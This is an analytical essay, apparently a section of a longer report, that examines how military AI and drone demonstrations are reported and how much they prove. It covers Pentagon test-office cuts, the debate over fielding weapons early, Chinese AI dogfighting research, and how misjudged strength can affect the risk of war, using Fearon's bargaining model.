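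Companies also have a reason to connect their demonstrations to new government programmes. In January 2026, one operator used software from Auterion to direct three drones with armour-piercing warheads at three targets in Florida. All three drones hit their targets, according to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Personnel from four armed services attended. In its announcement, relayed by Defense and Munitions, Auterion called the event an early preview of Swarm Forge, a project in an AI strategy the Pentagon had published the day before the test.

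Three hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 29%, by the method used for the 5–0 dogfights. The three drones ran the same software in a single coordinated strike, so their hits were less independent than this calculation assumes.

Governments also leave out results for security reasons, because an enemy who learned a drone's hit rate against each kind of jammer would know which jammer to build. Military buyers can still read the classified results, but the public and any legislators who don't see them are left with the company's version.

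### A drone that chose its own target

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish test from January 2026. The drone, ALMA, is a cheap loitering munition that BAE Systems Bofors is developing with smaller companies, including Scaleout Systems, which supplied the AI. According to InternetUA's summary of the article, the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it.

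People had started the mission and set its limits, and Amir's headline mentions a human-drawn map. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never intervened.

Marking a small search area on a map can make target recognition much easier. In the earlier example of ten missile launchers among 10,000 objects, fewer than 2% of the software's alerts were correct. If someone draws a boundary around 20 objects, three of them launchers, about 76% of the same software's alerts will be correct. A commander could sensibly draw such a boundary in war, but would have to know roughly where the launchers were.

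Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), leaves out more. It reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but gives no number of flights, missed targets or false alarms. It names a different airframe and different targets, so it may describe another flight at the same event. Scaleout advertises a mission "deep in the Swedish arctic" with no network connection and no "GPS-assisted handholding". The cold (−18°C) and fog would be hard on a drone anywhere, but the test site, Karlskoga, is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle, and the technical section lists drift in GPS positions among the sources of error.

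Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises full autonomy without continuous radio links, but the standby pilot had a continuous link to the drone during the test. If the software never used that link, the test supports the claim. But it doesn't show what would happen if the drone chose the wrong vehicle while jamming kept the pilot from stopping it.

BAE, which would sell the finished weapon, was more reserved than its software supplier. Its press release on the three-day event didn't mention the strike, according to InternetUA. InternetUA also notes that the Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the 1990s, so a weapon that chooses its own target was not new. ALMA's task was harder because a parked vehicle doesn't transmit a signal that reveals its position, as a radar does.

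### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Independent testers can ask for the conditions and failures that demonstrations leave out, but the Pentagon now has far fewer testers. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* limited the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant work that interfered with rapid deployment of the best weapons, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

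The cut to 30 civilians was a reduction of between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting count. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 civilian posts were filled, while the posts in a GAO table add up to 89. The table also shows 45 posts in January 2026, which matches Hegseth's limit for civilians and military staff combined, so the column may include both even though it is labelled civilian.

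The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the dropped programmes, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from two or three to nearly six.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but staff told the auditors that they had to cover fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which is especially bad for testing drones. Senator Warren's office says that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing routes were on the oversight list in February 2026.

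Warren's letter says GAO found that troops face a greater risk of receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but GAO's summary attributes that warning to the office's staff. The staff know the work but also have an interest in keeping it. The audit is strong evidence that the office can oversee less than before, but much weaker evidence that troops have received worse weapons.

By May 2026 the office had still not submitted a report on the effects of the cut, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026), although Congress had set a deadline of 60 days after a spending law took effect. By June the office was reviewing its workload. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has publicly archived the test reports that the office took off its website. A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its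 ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Ender's Foundry

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding. It also launched seven projects, including Swarm Forge and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and pass lessons more quickly between simulators, developers and forces in the field.

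If it works, Ender's Foundry could do on a large scale what engineers did for the racing drone Swift, whose simulator they corrected with flight data. But someone has to collect the data and check the results. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that unvalidated simulations can mislead decision-makers with overly optimistic results. They cite the F-35 fighter's combat simulator, which eventually became essential for tests too expensive or dangerous to fly but was very hard to make trustworthy.

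Schmidt and Guertin both ran the Pentagon's test office before the cut, so they aren't neutral about its value. Their concern still applies, because Ender's Foundry should produce more simulated results while the Pentagon has fewer independent staff to check them.

### The case for fielding early

Troops who wait for a better weapon have to fight with what they have, and some may die because the weapon arrived late. Testing on a range also can't reveal a countermeasure that the enemy has not yet used. The HX-2's first flights in Ukraine revealed faults that testing at Munster, where it earned a perfect score, had not, and soldiers later reported much better results. Supporters of early fielding expect this kind of improvement.

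Suppose an army can launch 1,000 drones a month in a war that lasts a year. If it fields them immediately, they hit 30% of the time for four months, and then engineers use what crews have learned to raise the rate to 60%. The army gets 6,000 hits. If it spends the first six months testing and then fields drones that hit 60% of the time, it gets only 3,600.

The result depends on whether engineers can fix the fault. If they can't, and the early drones keep hitting 30% of the time, the army again gets 3,600 hits but uses 12,000 drones instead of 6,000. Early fielding is therefore most attractive for cheap weapons that engineers can update quickly. An army learns less from it in peacetime, when it will find out about broken catapults and flat batteries but little about a rival's jammers.

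### The case against haste

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued the opposite at the launch of the CNAS report on testing military AI. He said that if fear of losing to China makes the Pentagon field AI as fast as possible, troops will discover on the battlefield that systems don't work as intended, while the enemy is trying to counter those systems. A fault in a targeting program could also kill civilians before anyone can learn from it.

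Rushing a system into use can also slow adoption. Special forces in Somalia disconnected the first Maven software because they found it useless, and Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones. After such an experience, a unit may be reluctant to try the next version, even if it is much better.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Shanahan expected AI updates to arrive within hours or days and thought outdated AI could be worse than none. Sending every update back to a central test facility would be impractical in a war, so he suggested training some members of combat units to test AI themselves. They would wear a special patch to show they had this training.

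Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, wanted developers to involve operators early and testers to examine how autonomous systems behave together. Such testing might have exposed the fault shared by the Navy's boats off California. He also worried that the Pentagon would move too slowly if it put personnel software through the same tests as weapons.

Both sides want quick updates and early contact with users, but the Pentagon has been slow to adopt even the reforms that could help with both. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for involving testers sooner, testing in short cycles and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, it had not addressed any of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

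The main disagreement is over independent oversight. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cut could speed up fielding but feared losing that oversight. Soldiers can quickly find out whether a drone works for them, but they are less able to discover that a company changed the target between trials or that a simulator leaves out enemy decoys.

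The argument for fielding a cheap drone early is strong in a war already under way, provided that crews record its failures and engineers act on them. The argument is much weaker for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) or software that chooses targets, because mistakes are more serious and a peacetime air force can't discover them in combat. These systems need independent tests before the government commits to buying large numbers of them.

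### Whether testing is the main bottleneck

Cutting tests shortens delays only to the extent that testing causes them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines eight bottlenecks in the adoption of military AI, using autonomous drones as an example. Testing and oversight are among them, but so are military culture, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and a weakened industrial base. Large-scale drone production would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't yet exist. The armed forces would also have to change their training, logistics and doctrine to use the drones well.

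If a drone programme takes five years, including one year of testing that can't overlap with anything else, abolishing the tests would save 20% of the time. Contracting reform could save nearly as much without removing any tests. Schmidt and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Replicator drone project awarded some prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months.

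Steckler's study draws on the author's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with experts, including members of Ukraine's armed forces. These sources are good evidence that the other barriers exist, but weaker evidence of how many months of delay each one adds. Testing could still be the main delay for a software update that takes engineers a day to write and needs no new factory.

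Steckler thinks a major war would lower many of the barriers, but perhaps too late to build the factories and retrain the troops. This supports starting production and training early, but not abandoning tests. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its tests by investing in better test environments and in teams that try to defeat its own systems, and expects trust to determine how widely troops use AI.

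## How demonstrations influence rivals and the risk of war

Rival governments watch the same demonstrations as a weapon's buyers but usually know less about the failures behind them. In principle, a demonstration could help cause a war in four steps. First, it leads a country to overrate its weapons, makes a rival feel threatened, or both. Second, both countries raise their military budgets. Third, each tests its new weapons less, for fear of falling behind. Fourth, when a crisis comes, both governments expect to win a war, and neither will settle for what the other offers.

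The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have repeatedly found overconfidence among officials and wargame players, and in one clear case from the Cold War, a country armed itself against missiles that didn't exist. There is much less evidence that any AI demonstration has had such effects.

### The bargaining condition

War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end can both do better by settling beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who must divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each player $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. But if each is certain of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both players that much.

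More generally, let $p$ be one side's estimate of its own chance of victory and $r$ the other side's estimate of its own chance. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs each expects from a war, as a share of the value of what they are disputing. The first side will accept no less than $p-c_1$ and the second no less than $r-c_2$. If the prize is divisible and both sides are neutral about risk, Fearon's formulas imply that no peaceful division satisfies both when

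$$p+r > 1+c_1+c_2.$$

Suppose each side expects costs of 0.1, which puts the threshold at 1.2. If both estimate their chances at 0.5, each will accept 0.4 or more, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than war. If both estimate their chances at 0.65, each wants at least 0.55. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no split can satisfy both.

If each side instead expected costs of 0.5, the threshold would be 2, and even two governments certain of victory could still find a deal, though only barely. Overconfidence about winning therefore rules out a deal between nuclear powers only if they also expect the war to stay limited. Uncrewed weapons might reduce the expected costs, because fewer of a country's own people would die. If each side's expected costs fell from 0.1 to 0.05, two governments that each put their chance of winning at 0.57 would be unable to find a deal.

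### Why both sides might expect to win

A demonstration brings two rivals closer to the threshold for war only if they interpret it differently. If they interpret it the same way, and one side raises its estimate of its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65 while the other lowers its own to 0.35, the total is still 1.

Errors in test results can cancel out in the same way. Suppose two countries have drones that hit 80% of targets in demonstrations and 40% in war, and that a side's chance of victory is its own hit rate divided by the sum of both hit rates. (This is a crude rule, but it shows the effect.) Generals who believe both sets of demonstrations estimate a 50% chance of victory, and so do generals who expect 40% from both. But if each country's generals believe their own demonstration and expect the enemy's drones to disappoint, each will estimate

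$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.4} \approx 67\%.$$

The two estimates add up to 1.33, which is above the threshold of 1.2. A test-to-combat gap can therefore contribute to a war if each side overlooks it in its own weapons but accounts for it in the enemy's.

Fearon gives three reasons why governments might disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may be emotionally committed to the idea that their soldiers are braver. Analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions because war is complex, as American forecasters did before the Gulf War. Each government may also have secret information about its own strengths. Fearon considers only this last reason fully rational, and thinks it is not enough to explain a war by itself. A rational government knows that its rival has secrets too, and both could gain by sharing them, so something must also be stopping them.

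### Experiments on overconfidence

Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and attack in a wargame experiment published in 2006. The 200 players acted as political leaders in a dispute, over networked computers, and predicted where they would rank among all the players. Those who attacked had predicted an average rank of about 60th, compared with about 75th for those who avoided war. Accurate predictions would average 100.5, so even the peaceful players were too optimistic. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

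The difference between the two groups was only 15 places out of 200. The researchers also measured the players' confidence rather than assigning it at random, so some other trait may have made the same people both confident and aggressive. Only the men were overconfident, and testosterone levels didn't predict how well players expected to do.

A further problem, which Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Dead Certain*, is that players in a competitive game may simply have been trying to win. For their follow-up, they gave 130 male students three imaginary crises and told them that there was no right answer. In each crisis, the students chose whether to make concessions, negotiate or attack, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed. More confident students chose more aggressive policies. But because they gave their ratings after choosing, some may have become confident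 because they had decided to attack. The crises also had no real outcomes, so nobody could say whether the confidence was excessive.

Students and volunteers may also be poor stand-ins for officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials, from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, of the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were therefore more prone to believing false statements than to rejecting true ones, a bias that could lead both sides in a dispute to overestimate their chances of victory.

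This is strong evidence about quick judgements, since the same bias appeared in all 19 groups of officials. It is weaker evidence about decisions to go to war, which usually take more effort than a survey answer. An earlier study cited in the article found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. The survey included no Chinese officials and did not ask how demonstrations affect confidence.

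### Chinese AI pilots and AlphaDogfight

China's work on AI fighter pilots, which the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 could have prompted, is the best public test of how a rival responds to an AI demonstration. In June 2021, Chinese state media reported that air force pilots were losing to an AI opponent in simulators. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* relays the account of Fang Guoyu, a skilled pilot who found the AI easy to beat at first. He later beat it narrowly with a new tactic, and the AI used the same tactic to beat him in the next session. Janes, a defence publisher, relays a version in which Fang ultimately couldn't defeat it.

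The War Zone points out that the story came entirely from state-controlled outlets and that it is unclear how widely the air force used the system. Still, the newspapers reported that the AI had been in use for "years". If so, Chinese pilots were probably training against it before the AlphaDogfight final in August 2020.

The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a later live test between two small drones, one flown by an AI and the other by a person on the ground using remote control. The human pilot dived to lure the AI into the ground and slowed suddenly to make it overshoot, but neither worked. The researchers stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't escape.

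The researchers, from a military aerodynamics centre in Sichuan, wrote that an era in which AI would be "king of the sky" was on the horizon. One fight is very weak evidence for that. By the method used earlier for the 5–0 dogfights, one win in one fight is compatible with a true win rate as low as 2.5%, and the human pilot was on the ground, without the view from a cockpit. The researchers were more cautious about the engineering, writing that flying with AI was much harder than simulating it because of the limited computing power on board, the unpredictable surroundings and the cost of a crash.

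The report is apparently based on *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which the journal received on 8 October 2022. AI agents first flew the American X-62A that December, so the Chinese flight can't have been a response to the American ones.

It could have been a reply to AlphaDogfight, which the team certainly knew about. Five of the paper's 32 references concern AlphaDogfight, Lockheed's agent or the wider ACE programme. But the paper also cites a NASA program from 1975 and Chinese studies from 2017 and 2018 that applied reinforcement learning to air combat before ACE began. *Development of a Human Piloted Air Combat Engagement Database* (Xue, Ma and colleagues, 2020) likewise presents AlphaDogfight as the latest step in a line of research that goes back to NASA in the 1960s.

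Engineers in the two countries have also run into the same problems. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), written partly by researchers from China's state aircraft manufacturer, discusses uncertainty, safety, the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions, and transfer to new conditions. The journalist Stephen Chen describes a team in Xi'an that is tackling a problem that has held back both militaries, by building an air-combat system that can explain its choices. People who work on the same task often arrive at similar methods without copying each other.

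The best explanation is therefore parallel development by researchers who followed the American work closely and used it as a benchmark. The South China Morning Post reported that an earlier paper from the Sichuan centre described an algorithm that learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. Asia Times plausibly suggests that China ran its dogfights to avoid being left behind, but the Sichuan team's stated reason for studying close combat was that it would make up 25–40% of future air combat. China publishes its defence budget only in broad categories, so outsiders can't check whether spending on AI pilots rose after August 2020.

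The War Zone attributed a surge of American interest in AI for air combat partly to Chinese developments. It quoted a US government commission's 2021 warning that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

### How threats grow in the retelling

Few officials or voters read the technical papers, and the accounts they read tend to exaggerate the results. The South China Morning Post's article on the drone dogfight reports that Heron's agent defeated "some of the most experienced F-16 pilots" in 2020, but the agent beat only one pilot, five times.

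American and other English-language readers also get inflated accounts of Chinese work. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) describes an AI that watches an enemy aircraft's control surfaces to predict its next turn. The researchers stressed that their system was for improving fire control rather than for fully autonomous strikes. The article gives the infrared sensor's resolution as 0.375 milliradians at a distance of 8 km. That angle covers 3 metres at that distance, so if it is the width of one pixel, a fighter's control surface would fill about one pixel and the sensor would have great difficulty detecting its movement.

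Ordinary military commentary can be mistaken for a leaked plan. The Washington Times (2026) called an article on the future of air warfare an "internal Chinese military report", although the Chinese military's newspaper had published it. The article predicted that air combat would inevitably become "intelligentized", the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the Chinese military has not released official guidance on what such warfare involves and keeps its definitions vague. American analysts can therefore find support for many different estimates of the threat among thousands of Chinese articles.

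These examples show how a demonstration could raise a rival's estimate of the threat, but not that any government changed its estimate as a result, since intelligence agencies have better sources than newspapers.

### The missile gap

The United States has armed against an exaggerated threat before. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first missile able to reach another continent, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

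By September 1961, American intelligence had used spy satellite photographs to cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. Sputnik was a real achievement, but one launch was very weak evidence of how many rockets the Soviet Union could build, and a video of one successful drone strike has the same limitation.

The false estimate helped build political support for more American missiles. It can't explain the whole build-up, because the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the gap was in its favour. The Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more.

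The missile gap is good evidence that an impressive demonstration can raise a rival's spending, but not that demonstrations make both sides overconfident. Americans who believed in the gap thought their country was weaker than it was, which moves the total in Fearon's condition away from the threshold. An exaggerated threat can therefore speed up an arms race without making the next crisis more likely to end in war, at least until the new weapons arrive and the country that bought them starts to feel strong.

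There is also little evidence that a rival's demonstrations lead countries to test less. The Pentagon cut its testing office to speed up fielding and save money. Warnings about China are common in that debate, but nobody has shown that a particular Chinese demonstration caused the cut.

### Why AI strength is hard to prove

If misjudged strength can cause wars, governments could try to prevent them by proving how strong they are. Fearon explains that simply announcing it doesn't work, because a weak country would also claim to be strong to gain concessions. Its rival therefore learns nothing from the claim. A convincing signal has to be one that a weak country couldn't or wouldn't want to send.

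His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, which Japan started and won. Russian leaders thought their victory was almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 1.4, and a deal would have required combined costs of at least 0.4. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

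AI makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's military capabilities. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but two drones with very different software can look identical from outside. Even a truthful demonstration may be out of date after the next software update.

A government could make a demonstration more convincing by announcing the number of attempts in advance. Take again the good drone that hits 80% of the time and the bad one that hits 20%. A film of one hit, chosen from ten attempts, would barely help a rival tell them apart. If the government instead announces ten shots and lets the rival's observers count the hits, the good drone will hit seven or more times in about 88% of such demonstrations, and the bad drone in less than 0.1%.

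The rival's observers would still suspect that the hosts had chosen an easy target or a day without jamming. To remove that doubt, the hosts would have to let the rival bring its own jammers and decoys, which would teach the rival how to defeat the drone. If the hosts refuse, the rival can't tell whether the drone works well, since the hosts would have reason to refuse either way.

Success in combat is more convincing than success on a test range because the enemy chooses the conditions. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. But combat also lets rivals study the weapon, and a weapon that succeeds against one enemy may not succeed against another with better jammers or air defences.

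### When a demonstration deters

A demonstration can make war less likely if it corrects a rival's overconfidence. Suppose one side rightly puts its chance of victory at 0.65 and its rival wrongly puts its own at 0.6. The two estimates total 1.25, just above the threshold of 1.2 that applies when war costs each side 0.1. If a convincing test persuades the rival to lower its estimate to 0.35, the total falls to 1 and a deal becomes possible. In 1904, a credible display of the Japanese army's quality might have had this effect on Russia.

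The rival will get a worse deal than it had expected, which gives it a reason to build up its forces. The same demonstration could prevent a war this year but start an arms race. The end of the missile gap may be an example. In October 1961, an American official publicly revealed how strong the United States was, which made it harder for Khrushchev to bluff. Some historians think that the exposure of Soviet weakness also encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

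A truthful demonstration can even create a reason to attack, if it shows that a country will soon be much stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because the rising country can't credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Let its chance of victory be $p_1$ this year and $p_2$ from next year on, and let $\delta$ be the weight each year's benefits carry compared with those of the year before. War costs the declining country $c$, measured in years of full control over whatever is in dispute. In his model, the declining country does better by attacking now if

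$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

With $p_1=0.5$, $\delta=0.9$ and $c=1$, the declining country does better by attacking if the rising country's chance of winning a war will exceed about 57%, even if the rising country offers everything in dispute for the first year. Neither side in this model is overconfident, and both agree about who is stronger, so better testing would not prevent the attack. A slower rise is less dangerous because the rising country can make concessions along the way.

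The Air Force revealed its AI dogfights years before any CCA fleet could be ready, so a rival had time to worry about the aircraft before it had to face them. There is no sign that this led China to consider an attack, and a few uncrewed jets would probably not change the balance of power as quickly as the example assumes.

### Caution and other reasons to arm

Leaders who know that their AI is unreliable may become more cautious. If both sides in the earlier example lower their estimates from 0.5 to 0.45, the total falls to 0.9, which leaves more room for a deal. Unreliable weapons also make the outcome of a war harder to predict. Fearon observes that technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely can make war less attractive to governments that care most about survival.

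Specialists in both countries know about the weaknesses. In a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone in 2024, Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said there was no civilian or military route for certifying machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The Sichuan team described similar difficulties. Decision-makers need to hear these doubts in a crisis, but enthusiastic contractors and officials may filter them out.

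*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports an experiment in which two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. Telling leaders how much a weapon's hit rate dropped from the test range to the front might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

Countries also have reasons unrelated to demonstrations for building military AI. The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap drones can destroy expensive vehicles, and armies short of recruits want machines to replace people. RAND (2026), which analysed more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military, connects China's work on AI to its goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. A government with that goal would have reason to develop AI pilots even if DARPA had held the AlphaDogfight Trials in secret.
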